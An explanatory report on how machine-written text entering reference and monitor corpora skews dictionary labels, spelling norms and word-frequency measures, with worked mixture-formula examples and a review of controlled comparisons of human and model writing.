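# Machine-Generated Text in the Corpora That Define Linguistic Norms

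## What reference corpora are and how norms are drawn from them

A corpus is a large, searchable collection of texts, and a reference corpus is one that linguists treat as the standard record of how people use a language. Dictionary editors search these collections to decide which words to include and how to describe them. Spelling authorities use them to see which of two competing forms writers prefer, and psychologists and teachers use them to find how common each word is. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of published text has come wholly or partly from language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. A corpus that keeps adding new text will include some of this material, so its counts will mix human usage with model output.

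### Three types of corpus

How exposed a corpus is to machine-generated text depends on when and how its builders collected it. The British National Corpus is balanced, meaning that its builders planned the mix of texts. It holds 100 million words of late twentieth-century British English, 90% written and 10% spoken. *What is the BNC?*, the corpus's own page, lists written sources ranging from regional newspapers and academic books to unpublished letters and school essays. For part of the spoken material, volunteers of different ages, regions and social classes recorded their own conversations. The builders took samples of 45,000 words from long single-author books, to limit the influence of any one writer's style. The corpus is also closed, as they finished it in 1994 and have added no texts since. It therefore contains no text from present-day language models, but it also can't be used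 to study later words such as "blog".

The builders of a web corpus give up much of that control to gain size. The TenTen family, which the corpus service Sketch Engine offers in more than 50 languages, has a target of at least 10 billion words per language. Sketch Engine's *TenTen Corpus Family* explains that a crawler downloads pages and other programs remove menus, advertisements, long passages in the wrong language and repeated paragraphs. The builders then check samples from the largest sites and remove spam and poor text. The newest English corpus in the family has 52 billion words, downloaded between October 2021 and January 2022, according to Sketch Engine's *enTenTen*. ChatGPT appeared some months later, in November 2022, so none of that text can have come from it. Each document in these corpora carries the date of its download, which can be years after it was written, so a download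 date after ChatGPT's release doesn't establish whether ChatGPT could have been used.

Monitor corpora are continually updated with new text. The English-language corpus News on the Web has collected text from online newspapers and magazines in 20 countries since 2010. It adds several million words a night and now holds more than 25 billion. Sketch Engine's *English Trends corpus* describes another, which had passed 90 billion words by April 2026 and grows each week by about 100 million, the size of the British National Corpus. Linguists use monitor corpora to date new words and track their spread. Of the three types of corpus, monitor corpora are the most useful for studying recent change and the most exposed to machine-written text.

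### Entries, senses and labels in dictionaries

Most uses of a corpus begin with counting. Software first assigns each word to a lemma, its dictionary form, so that "goes", "went" and "gone" all count towards "go". The software makes mistakes. For example, when Estonian lexicographers looked up *oskar*, a rare word for a pig, they found only the man's name Oskar.

Editors need enough occurrences of a word to say anything reliable about it. They then separate its senses by looking at its collocates, the words that appear near it unusually often. *Removing Spam from Web Corpora Through Supervised Learning* (Suchomel, 2020) examined a large English web corpus in which the strongest collocates of "house" included "publishing", "opera", "auction" and "haunted". An editor can see several different kinds of house from that list alone.

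Labels such as "informal" are harder to base on counts, and a group at the Institute of the Estonian Language tried to do so systematically. For *Keelekorpus kui leksikograafi abiline kõnekeelsuse tuvastamisel* (roughly, "The corpus as the lexicographer's aid in identifying informal language"), Risberg, Tuulik and colleagues (2025) drew 240 words from two dictionaries. Nine lexicographers divided up the words and used the Estonian National Corpus to judge which were informal, without being told which already had a label. For the 209 words with enough usable evidence, the team calculated the share of each word's occurrences that came from blogs and forums, where people mostly publish without an editor. This share averaged 52% for words judged informal and 23% for the others.

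The team then chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups, which was 36%. Of the words judged informal, 81% scored at or above that figure, and 81% of the rest scored below it. *Akva*, short for "aquarium", scored 99% and *spets*, "expert", 79%, while *tugimaantee*, a class of main road, scored 5%. Blogs and forums make up 27% of the corpus, so a word spread evenly across all its texts would score 27%. The cut-off therefore applies only to this version of the corpus, and Risberg's team warn that lexicographers must recalculate it for the next. They also offer it only as a guide and leave the final decision to the editor. Still, a label can depend directly on the make-up of the corpus, because the figures change if the blogs in the next version are written in a different style, for whatever reason.

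Interpreting corpus counts still requires judgement. Of 100 words already labelled informal, the lexicographers would have kept the label for only 39 based on the corpus evidence. *The role of subjectivity in lexicography*, by Risberg, Aedmaa and colleagues, describes a later exercise in which three annotators judged each of 1,330 word meanings and agreed unanimously on just 44% of them. Usage also changes. *Aku*, a short form of the word for "battery", was labelled informal in the 1976 edition of the standard Estonian dictionary but had lost the label by 1999. Between February and September 2025, the editors cut the number of informal labels planned for the new edition from 1,330 to 1,202. They cannot revise the printed version for another seven years, so any errors in it will remain at least that long.

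### Spelling

The Council for German Orthography (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung) publishes the official German spelling norm, which consists of a set of rules and a word list of about 7,000 entries, and it also consults a corpus. Some entries give two spellings equal standing, such as *Biografie* and *Biographie*. The Council's *Grundlagen der deutschen Rechtschreibung* lists updates in 2011, 2017 and 2024, all meant to keep the rules in step with changes in the language. According to Kunkel-Razum (2024), governments set up the Council in 2004 partly to base spelling decisions more firmly on observed writing. The Duden dictionaries had worked from such observation since 1880.

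Much of the evidence comes from the German Reference Corpus, which the Leibniz Institute for the German Language in Mannheim maintains. It had reached 63.8 billion tokens (running words and punctuation marks) by May 2026, according to workshop slides in CMLC's *Flash presentations of posters* (2026). KorAP's *Corpus*, the guide to one of the collection's search platforms, notes that the collection includes texts the Council specifically requires. The Council can remove variants from the list when they fall out of use and add new ones as they spread.

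Lang, Gierke and Tu (2025), in *Orthographic diversity in Large Language Models*, describe how a model's spelling could influence the norm in this way. Individual spelling choices add up in newspapers and other widely read texts, readers learn from those texts what is correct, and the Council then bases its decisions on corpora that contain them. If journalists write with the help of models, the models' preferred spellings could gain authority. Those preferences do not always match German usage. In a test of six models on 48 foreign words, the models mostly agreed with the corpus on words that vary between *ee* and *é*. Among words that vary between *f* and *ph*, the *f* spelling was more common in the corpus for all but two, but the models often gave *ph* the higher probability. The work is preliminary, and in pilot runs on four words, the spellings the models produced did not follow directly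 from those probabilities.

### Frequency norms and the Zipf scale

A frequency norm is a published figure for how often a word occurs. Psychologists depend on these figures because people recognise common words faster than rare ones. To test whether people recognise emotional words faster than neutral ones, for example, psychologists have to compare words of similar frequency, or the result may reflect frequency alone. Teachers also use these figures to decide which vocabulary to introduce first.

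*SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014), a widely used set of word counts, draws on the subtitles of nine BBC channels from 2010 to 2012, about 201 million words from 45,099 broadcasts. Its counts were better than those from the British National Corpus at predicting how quickly people recognise words, although the subtitles cover a much narrower range of sources. Other lists, such as wordfreq, pool several kinds of text. Wordfreq's maintainer has stopped updating it because of machine-written material.

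Raw counts depend on the size of the corpus, so researchers usually convert them to occurrences per million words. That unit has an awkward history. An influential list from 1967 rested on a corpus of only a million words, where no word could score below 1, and many users came to think of 1 per million as the bottom of the range. In SUBTLEX-UK about 80% of the distinct words fall below it. van Heuven and colleagues therefore proposed a logarithmic scale and named it after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf:

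Zipf value = log10(occurrences per billion words) = log10(occurrences per million words) + 3

"Muffin" occurs about 10 times per million words in the subtitles. That is 10,000 times per billion, and the base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4, so "muffin" has a Zipf value of 4. "Cornerstone" occurs about once per million words and has a value of 3, while "bedroom" occurs about 100 times per million and has a value of 5. The border between rare and common words lies between 3 and 4. Each point on the scale is a tenfold difference in frequency, and doubling a word's frequency adds about 0.3, however common the word already is.

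The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the published formula adds 1 to every word's count and slightly enlarges the assumed size of the corpus. A word absent from the subtitles then gets a Zipf value of 0.70, and a word that occurs ten times gets 1.74.

Nearly half of the effect of word frequency on recognition speed occurs among words that appear less than once per million, where frequency differences are based on small counts. In a corpus the size of SUBTLEX-UK, a word at 1 per million appears about 200 times, so another 200 occurrences from a single unusual source would double its apparent frequency.

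### The assumption behind the counts, and its troubles before 2022

Dictionary labels, approved spellings and Zipf values all depend on the assumption that the text in the corpus is a sample of people's language use. Each occurrence represents a writer's or speaker's choice, and together they represent the choices of everyone the corpus missed. A lopsided sample can still be useful. For example, researchers who know that the German Reference Corpus has very little contemporary fiction can allow for that. Text that no person composed is a different problem, because it adds occurrences that are not evidence of what people say.

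Web corpora had this problem well before ChatGPT. *Detecting Spam in Web Corpora* (Baisa and Suchomel, 2012) described fake websites that their owners had filled with generated or half-generated text to raise another site's position in search results. In *Web spam* (2013), Kilgarriff and Suchomel named spam as the biggest difference between two corpora they had crawled the same way in 2008 and 2012.

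Suchomel later measured how much such pages can distort word counts. He trained a classifier on 1,630 hand-labelled pages, 146 of them spam, and ran it over an English web corpus from 2015. The cleaned corpus kept 55% of the original 33 billion tokens. "Viagra" fell from 230 occurrences per million to 3.4, or from 5.4 to 3.5 on the Zipf scale. Before the cleaning, it was more than twice as frequent as "bedroom" is on British television. The frequency of "essay", which had been inflated by sites selling coursework, dropped by a factor of ten, whereas that of "play games" hardly changed. Spam also affected the collocates of words with no obvious link to it. "Geisha" was the fifth-strongest collocate of "house" before the cleaning and was outside the top hundred afterwards.

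In tests, the classifier caught about 71% of spam pages, but more than a quarter of the pages it flagged were good text. Suchomel accepted losing good pages because a corpus of many billions of words can do without some of them.

In smaller languages, much of the trouble came from machine translation. An annotator reviewed the largest websites in a 2019 Estonian crawl, which held 77% of the corpus's pages. Sites she marked as computer-generated accounted for 16% of the pages covered, and most of that material was machine-translated. The figure is approximate because she judged each site as a whole, but it means that roughly one in six of these pages was unsuitable as evidence of Estonian three years before ChatGPT was released.

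Much of the older spam was easy for a reader to recognise. One page in Suchomel's material was an ice hockey report in which a program had swapped words for synonyms, so that a player "completed with 2 aims" instead of finishing with two goals. Current language models produce fluent text, and the words they overuse are mostly standard ones that no spam filter would look for. Suchomel expected this in 2020, when he wrote that detection methods based on language models would "just compete with the same language models generating non-text".

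### Four kinds of text that "AI text" can mean

Discussions of AI text in corpora often conflate four cases that affect the counts differently. In fully generated text, a model writes all the words in response to a person's request. Whatever the person wanted to express, a corpus that includes the text records the model's vocabulary and phrasing.

Text that a model has edited is harder to classify. A writer may ask for a spelling check and get back a draft with three commas moved, or ask for a "more professional" version and find every sentence reworded. The ideas are the writer's in both cases, but the word frequencies in the second draft are much like those in generated text. The term "machine-written" covers both fully generated text and text that a model has substantially edited. There is no agreed threshold for substantial editing, so two studies can report different shares of machine-written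 text in the same collection without either being wrong.

A human wrote the original of a machine-translated text in another language, but a program chose the words that the corpus counts. Suchomel lists machine-translated text separately from computer-generated text and excludes both, reasoning that a corpus should contain natural and authentic sentences in the language it represents. The distinction has become harder to apply now that people also translate with general-purpose language models.

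The last kind is human writing that resembles a model's. Someone who reads a lot of model prose may start to use "delve", a word that models use unusually often, in emails written without a model. This uptake is ordinary language change, since people have always picked up words from what they read. A reference corpus should record it, because filtering it out would delete real usage. But the count for "delve" rises both when people adopt the word and when models write more of the text. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know who or what produced the words, which is why recordings of unscripted speech and texts of known origin are valuable.

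## Theory: how a machine-written share changes counts and trends

Machine-written text in a corpus can shift a word's count away from human usage. The size of the shift depends on the machine share, α, and the overuse ratio, r. The machine share is the fraction of the corpus's words that models wrote. The overuse ratio is the word's frequency in model text divided by its frequency in comparable human text.

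The worked examples below use invented words and round numbers, except where they name a source. They mostly set α at 2% and 24%, close to what Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated for December 2021 and August 2026 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, although their figures are shares of web pages, not words.

### The mixture formula

Suppose people use a word h times per million words and models use it m times. Then:

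observed frequency = (1 − α) × h + α × m

Because m is r times h, the same formula can be written as:

observed frequency = h × [1 + α(r − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the inflation factor. If people use a word 10 times per million words and models use it 100 times, r is 10. With α at 24%, people's text contributes 7.6 occurrences per million words and models' text contributes 24. The total is 31.6, about 3.2 times the human frequency, and the word's Zipf value rises from 4.0 to 4.5. Models wrote about three quarters of the word's occurrences, so an editor who reads ten randomly chosen examples should expect seven or eight to come from models.

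The same formula underlies much research on AI use in academic writing. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) applies it to single words in the abstracts of scientific papers. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to sentences, treating a collection of peer reviews as a mixture of human and model text in unknown proportions.

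The formula works best when human and machine-written texts cover the same subjects, which isn't always true on the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 5.8% of .gov pages. If machine-written text adds a lot of advertising to a corpus, words typical of advertising will become more frequent even if models use them no more than human copywriters do. Researchers can reduce this problem by applying the formula to each type of text separately and combining the results.

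### Why overused words change more than avoided ones

This table gives the inflation factor for different values of r and α.

| Overuse ratio (r) | α = 2% | α = 24% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (models never use the word) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 1 (same rate as people) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 3.16 | 5.50 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 24.76 | 50.50 |

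At a machine share of 24%, a word that models never use loses only 24% of its frequency, or 0.12 on the Zipf scale, because people wrote the other 76% of the text. Overused words have no such limit. If models use a word 100 times as often as people do, its count is almost 25 times what it would be if people had written all the text.

The gains and losses in occurrences balance, however, because each word a model writes replaces another. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to revise 10,000 real abstracts. In computer science, "significant" doubled from 0.09 to 0.18 occurrences per abstract, while "is" fell by 14%, from 2.01 to 1.73. The drop in "is" was about three times as large in occurrences, but most people looking for signs of AI would notice "significant" first.

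The asymmetry can distort frequency norms. Suppose a psychologist needs two words that people use equally often, and both have a true Zipf value of 3.5. If one has r = 10 and models never use the other, then with α at 24% their published values would be 4.0 and about 3.4. The first word would appear four times as common as the second.

### How a rising machine share creates a false trend

If α stayed the same, a word's counts would be wrong by a constant factor and its trend would still be reliable. But α has been rising. Suppose people keep using the example word 10 times per million while α rises from 2% to 24%. The observed frequency rises from 11.8 to 31.6 per million, so the word appears to become about 2.7 times as common. Over the four years and eight months between Visokay's two dates, that is an apparent growth of more than 20% a year.

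A rising machine share can also hide real change. If models never use a word and people use it at a constant rate, it appears to decline by 22% over the same period. If people use it 25% more, it still appears to decline by about 3%.

The overuse ratio changes too. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less frequent in abstracts soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while "significant" kept becoming more frequent. They suggest that researchers had begun to select or edit model outputs. Newer models also tend to use different words. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that models such as DeepSeek and GPT-5 are especially likely to use "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and that neither word clearly exceeded its expected frequency in real titles until 2025.

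The decline of a marker word is weak evidence that people are using models less. If the machine-written share α doubles from 12% to 24% while r, the ratio of the word's frequency in machine text to its frequency in human text, falls from 10 to 3, the inflation factor drops from 2.08 to 1.48 and the word's measured frequency falls by 29%.

Changes in a corpus's mix of sources can produce trends as well, and a standard calculation separates these from changes within each source:

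change in a source's contribution = average size × change in frequency + average frequency × change in size

Here "size" means the source's share of the corpus. Visokay and colleagues applied this method to the share of pages with AI text, which rose by 21.7 percentage points. The sites with the fewest links from important sites accounted for 17.1 of those points. Of these, 15.7 came from AI text becoming more common on these sites and only 1.4 from these sites making up more of the web. The same calculation for a word would remove the effect of a changing mix of sources, but the change within each source could still come from people or models.

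### Why one frequency series can't identify the cause

Suppose a linguist sees only that a word has risen from 11.8 to 31.6 occurrences per million, and knows that models use it 100 times per million. At least three explanations fit the final figure exactly:

| Machine share at the end | Human frequency at the end | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 10.0 per million (no change) | 31.6 per million |
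| 12% | 22.3 per million | 31.6 per million |
| 2% | 30.2 per million | 31.6 per million |

People's use of the word hasn't changed in the first case and has tripled in the last. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A corpus a hundred times larger would give a more precise estimate of the 31.6 but wouldn't help the linguist choose between the explanations.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out what an analyst can learn from data when only the maximum share of errors is known. For a word count, the human frequency is at most the observed frequency divided by (1 − α). If the word makes up a smaller fraction of the text than α, the lower limit is zero. No English word makes up close to 24% of ordinary text, so at that machine share the lower limit is zero for every word. In the example, the human frequency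 could be anywhere from 0 to 41.6 per million. An estimate of α on its own limits how much a count can understate human use, but it can't rule out that models wrote nearly all the occurrences.

Those limits apply to the text that people wrote. It is harder to say how the whole population would have written without models, because people who use them may already have written differently from people who don't. If the analyst can't assume that the two groups wrote alike, Horowitz and Manski's upper limit for the example rises to just over 24% of all words, which is too high to be useful in practice.

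*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) interprets increases in AI-associated words in news writing as uptake. But if some of the articles are machine-written, the same increases could appear without any journalist changing their habits.

### What evidence would separate the causes

One approach is to estimate α and the models' word frequencies independently. Liang and colleagues take reviews that people wrote before ChatGPT and generate others with a model. They use both sets to calculate how likely each sentence in a new collection would be if a person had written it and if a model had, then find the α that makes the whole collection most likely. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) proposes isolating a model's effect on word frequencies by comparing a corpus of papers with a copy that a model has revised.

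Using many words also helps test whether only α has changed. If so, each word's frequency should have changed by α(r − 1) as a proportion of its original level, with the same α for every word. Geng and Trotta estimate a single share from many words, including words that models avoid. Large departures from the pattern would suggest that something besides α has changed. However, if people adopt words roughly in proportion to the models' preferences, the pattern will still hold and the estimate of α will be too high. Geng and Trotta acknowledge that some authors may have picked up the style from using ChatGPT elsewhere.

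These estimates also need a baseline for what people would have written without models. Geng and Trotta use the average frequency before ChatGPT, which assumes that human usage would have stayed constant. That is doubtful for some words, since *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that many words that rose sharply in 2024 and 2025 had already been increasing over the previous decade. Word use also differs between groups of authors. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates α for each combination of country and field, first with a pooled human baseline and then with the group's own. It also runs both estimates on papers from 2021, when α should be close to zero.

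Detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a text is machine-written, can also be used to estimate α, but this method has its own identification problem. A detector may flag more pages because models wrote more of them or because it wrongly flags more human writing. Visokay and colleagues assume that the false positive rate changed only once, after 2021, and estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. In a pilot, they instead let the rate drift from one web snapshot to the next. The estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which version was better.

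Researchers don't need to estimate α if they use only texts known to be written by people. Records of the writing process could establish that a person wrote a text, but people who agree to keep such records may not be typical writers.

Unscripted speech is useful for the same reason, since people in conversation rarely read out a model's words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compares spoken English before and after 2022, using synonyms of the marker words as a baseline. A rise in the marker words in such recordings is good evidence that people's usage has changed, but it doesn't show that models caused the change, because the speakers might have adopted the words anyway. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that showing a model's influence requires either an estimate of what would have happened without models or an experiment that exposes people to model text.

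### Correcting a count

With estimates of α and r, a researcher can reverse the mixture formula:

human frequency = observed frequency ÷ [1 + α(r − 1)]

For the example word, this gives 31.6 ÷ 3.16 = 10 per million. A second version uses the models' frequency, m, directly:

human frequency = (observed frequency − α × m) ÷ (1 − α)

This also gives 10 with the correct inputs. The second version is better when people may have started using the word more, because a ratio measured against older human text would then be out of date. But it is more sensitive to errors in α, as the following table shows. In each row, only the input named in the first column is wrong.

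| Input used | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values (α = 24%, r = 10, m = 100) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| α = 20% | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| α = 9% | 17.5 | 24.8 |
| r = 5, or m = 50 | 16.1 | 25.8 |

The second version can give a negative answer. If the researcher sets α at 32%, models would account for 32 occurrences per million, more than the corpus contains. Either α or m must then be too high, so the calculation is also a useful check on those two values.

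Errors in r are likely because the ratio depends on the type of text. In Geng and Trotta's test, revision by GPT-3.5 raised the frequency of "significant" by 53% in astrophysics abstracts and by 308% in mathematics abstracts. A single ratio for all of science would therefore overcorrect one field or undercorrect the other. For words that models and people use at similar rates, the correction and any error in it are small.

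### Page share and word share

The formula uses the share of words written by models, but most web audits report a share of pages. The two shares differ when machine-written pages are longer or shorter than average. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words contain AI text, compared with 15.2% of those with fewer than 150. They assume their detectors are equally sensitive at all lengths, so part of this difference could be a measurement effect.

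To see how much page length could matter, suppose short, medium and long pages average 100, 220 and 1,000 words. Using the study's estimates for each group, AI text would then make up about 28% of words, compared with 23.6% of pages, provided that models wrote every word on the pages counted as AI.

Models may not have written every word on these pages, because the study also counts pages that a model only edited. In a set of essays and scientific texts written jointly by people and models, which the researchers used to compare detectors, the median share of model-written text was 77%. If the same were true of web pages, the estimated share of model-written words would fall to about 22%. Removing duplicates and spam changes the share again, so an estimate for the web doesn't transfer directly to a corpus built from it.

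### Effects on keyness tests

Linguists use keyness tests to find words that are unusually frequent in one corpus compared with another. One common measure, log-likelihood, shows how strong the evidence for a difference is. CASS's *Log Ratio*, a guide from a research centre at Lancaster University, points out that log-likelihood doesn't measure how large the difference is. The Log Ratio measure gives that size in doublings, so 1 means twice as frequent and 2 means four times as frequent.

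If two samples of 10 million words had machine shares of 2% and 24%, the example word would appear about 118 times in the first and 316 times in the second. The log-likelihood is about 94, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, and the Log Ratio is 1.4. Both measures correctly show that the samples differ, but a linguist would be wrong to interpret this as a change in human usage.

Common words can also become keywords. Suppose people use a word 10,000 times per million and models use it 14% less often. Its count would fall by only 3% between the two samples, and its Log Ratio would be close to zero, but its log-likelihood would be about 48. *Measuring Keyness* describes a general bias of significance tests towards frequent words and of measures of size towards very rare ones. A researcher who uses only one type of measure will tend to miss part of the models' effect.

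A contaminated reference corpus causes the opposite error. If a linguist compares new essays written entirely by humans with a reference corpus in which α is 24%, the essay writers will appear to avoid the example word, because the normal human rate is less than a third of the rate in the reference corpus.

### The number of documents containing a word

Some researchers count the documents in which a word appears, so that one text repeating it many times can't dominate the result. *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, a guide to the corpus analysis program AntConc, describes a version of log-likelihood that uses these counts. Counting documents protects against a single unusual source, but much less against model text spread over thousands of sites.

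Document counts follow the same mixture formula, with α now meaning the share of documents. They grow more slowly for common words, because a document counts only once however often the word appears in it. If documents are 500 words long and words occur at random, a word that people use 1,000 times per million will appear in about 39% of their documents. If a model uses the word ten times as often, it will appear in about 99% of the model's documents, only 2.5 times the share. For a word that people use 10 times per million, the same tenfold difference in frequency makes the share nearly ten times as large.

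Document length therefore affects the results. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) searched for the same groups of words in abstracts and in full papers. One group appeared in about half as many abstracts as full papers, and another in 7% as many. Estimates based on abstracts are therefore not interchangeable with those based on full papers, even when both use the same words.

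Document counts do have one advantage, which is that they can give a minimum for α:

observed share − expected share = α × (share of machine-written documents with the word − share of human documents with it)

The difference in brackets can't be more than 1, so α must be at least as large as the gap on the left. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) applied this reasoning to groups of words, counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. Two groups with no words in common gave gaps of 11.1 and 11.0 percentage points. Their agreement is reassuring, but the gap is a valid minimum for α only if the expected share is right. If people had also adopted the words in their own writing, some of the gap would come from that change.

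### Rare and new words

The ratio r is undefined for a word that people never use, because the human frequency is zero. The first form of the mixture formula still works and gives an observed frequency of α × m. If models produce a certain new word once per 100 million words, it would appear about 24 times in a corpus of 10 billion words with a machine share of 24%, perhaps on many different sites. A lexicographer could easily mistake it for a rare word in real use. Van Heuven and colleagues removed every word that occurred in only one broadcast, and most of these were typing errors or noises such as "zzzzzzzzzzzz". Simple filters like this may not help, because a word that models generate on several sites would pass a similar test.

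Models may also not use words coined after their training. Such a word loses at most a fraction α of its frequency, which has little effect on a common word but can remove a rare one from the corpus. If people use a word once per 100 million words, a purely human corpus of that size has about a 37% chance of not containing it. If models wrote 24% of the corpus and never used the word, the chance rises to about 47%.

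Correcting the counts of very rare words is usually impractical. To observe a word that people use about once per 100 million words 20 times, a researcher would need about 2 billion words of model output, even if models used it as often as people do.

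## Controlled comparisons of human and model writing

To correct a word count for machine-written text, a researcher needs to know how often models use the word compared with people writing the same kind of text. The usual method is to give a model the first part of a human text, ask it to continue, and compare its continuation with the original one. Because both follow the same opening, differences between them are unlikely to come from topic or genre.

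### AI Brown and AI Koditex

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, describe two free corpora they built in this way. The English corpus starts from BE21, a reference corpus of 500 samples of recent British English, each about 2,000 words long. The samples cover press, academic and general writing and several kinds of fiction. The Czech one starts from 676 written samples in the multi-genre corpus Koditex. They left out translations, because translation software might have helped to produce them.

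The Czech National Corpus' *AI-Brown* (2025) compares human text with model continuations in English and Czech. Each model received the first 500 words of a human-written sample and continued it. The rest of the sample, about 1,500 words in English, serves as the comparison. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and range from davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to GPT-4.5. Most continued each sample at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is. The English corpus has 27.7 million tokens from 16 models, and the Czech corpus has 21.5 million from 14.

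Two of the English models, davinci-002 and one version of Llama 3.1, are base models, trained only to predict text. The others are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to answer questions and carry out requests. Products such as ChatGPT use instruction-tuned models, so models of this kind probably produced most of the model text now on the web.

The phrase "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in AI Brown and 7 times per million in BE21, an overuse ratio of about 32. If 24% of a corpus were machine-generated, the mixture formula would put the phrase's frequency at about 59 per million, more than eight times the human figure. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million in AI Brown and never in BE21. BE21 contains only about a million words, so the human figures are based on very few occurrences. The longer phrase is rare or absent in the base models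 but common in instruction-tuned models from several companies.

Some of the most frequent phrases in AI Koditex, a corpus of model-written Czech, came from faults in individual models. The top four-word sequence in the human corpus, *bez ohledu na to* ("regardless"), occurs about 15 times per million words. In AI Koditex, *a to je to* ("and that is the") occurs 346 times per million, but Gemini 2.0 Flash alone produced four fifths of the occurrences. Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated *proti* ("against") about a thousand times in a single text, which put "against against against against" among the ten most frequent sequences. *Ať už jde o* (roughly "whether it is") is better evidence of a shared tendency, because it occurs 71 times per million and several companies' models use it. Anyone calculating overuse ratios from such a corpus should check how many models and texts each count comes from.

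### Style across registers

Linguists often study style with a method Douglas Biber developed in 1988, which groups features that tend to occur together into dimensions. Stories, for example, contain many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts contain few of either, so both count towards a text's score for narrative style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček scored the English texts on Biber's six dimensions, which combine 67 features, and the Czech texts on eight dimensions that combine 137.

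Human texts also change style as they go on. The benchmark allows for this by comparing each model's average shift with the variation between the two parts of the human texts:

shift on a dimension = average difference between human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two human parts

The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so a lower score means a closer match.

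In English, most models moved towards dense, informational prose and spelled out what a human writer would have left to the context. They imitated narrative style fairly well. The base version of Llama 3.1 had the best overall score, close to the normal variation within human texts. In Czech, the best score was close to 40, from Claude 3 Opus. That is about as poor as the scores of the weakest models in English, which were just over 40. Ratios measured in English are therefore a poor guide to smaller languages.

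When GPT-3.5 Turbo received the long hidden instructions that ChatGPT had used, its English was closer in style to GPT-4's than to its own output under a short prompt. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on these dimensions, but vocabulary was generally at least as varied at the higher setting.

### Grammar and vocabulary in six models

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used the same continuation method on a larger scale. They began with 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and television and film scripts. Six models each continued an excerpt of about 500 words from every text with about 500 words of their own. After the team removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

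GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door behind her", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used agentless passives, such as "the door was closed", about half as often. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones from the same family. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer than the instruction-tuned versions.

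Individual words differed far more than grammar did. The table shows overuse ratios for three words.

| Word | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| camaraderie | 162 | 171 | 24 |
| intricate | 119 | 129 | 27 |
| palpable | 95 | 145 | 47 |

"Tapestry" had a ratio of 155 and appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. Many of these words would be unremarkable in a novel, but the models also used them in genres where people rarely do. The base models showed no comparable overuse of particular words. One did use "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, but largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

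The ratios for rare words are imprecise because the human continuations total only about 4 million words, so a word that people use once per million appears in them about four times. The ratios also vary widely between models. If machine-generated text made up 24% of a corpus, the frequency of "intricate" would be multiplied by about 29 using GPT-4o's ratio and by about 7 using Llama's. A web corpus contains text from many models in unknown proportions, so neither figure would be right for it.

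### Features that recur and features that vary

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies, of which 40 examined English and 25 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The studies covered eleven languages in all, far fewer than the 34 in the later study of news. Only nine studies used more than one prompt.

One of the most consistent findings is that models use a narrower range of vocabulary than humans, although two studies report the opposite. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a common measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as texts get longer. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.73 for human peer reviews and 0.57 to 0.70 for reviews by 12 models. But the human reviews averaged 155 words and the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516, so length may explain part of the gap.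 AI Brown's compilers avoided this problem by measuring variety within stretches of 100 words, and on this measure several of Anthropic's models came close to the human level.

The finding may not hold for newer models or informal writing either. In *Represented but misread* (2026), recent models imitating a private group chat used more varied vocabulary and more verbs than the students whose messages served as the comparison.

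Studies also repeatedly find that models write in a formal, noun-heavy style, but the findings on adjectives conflict. The survey reports that models use fewer adjectives than people do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with models had 33% more adjectives, 14% more nouns and half as many pronouns compared with essays people wrote themselves.

Punctuation varies more. Studies in the survey found fewer commas, dashes, semicolons and question marks in model text than in human text, although many readers now regard the em dash as a sign of AI. The models may have changed, since much of the surveyed work used early versions of ChatGPT. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models picked up the em dash from text formatted in Markdown and that human ratings then reinforced its use.

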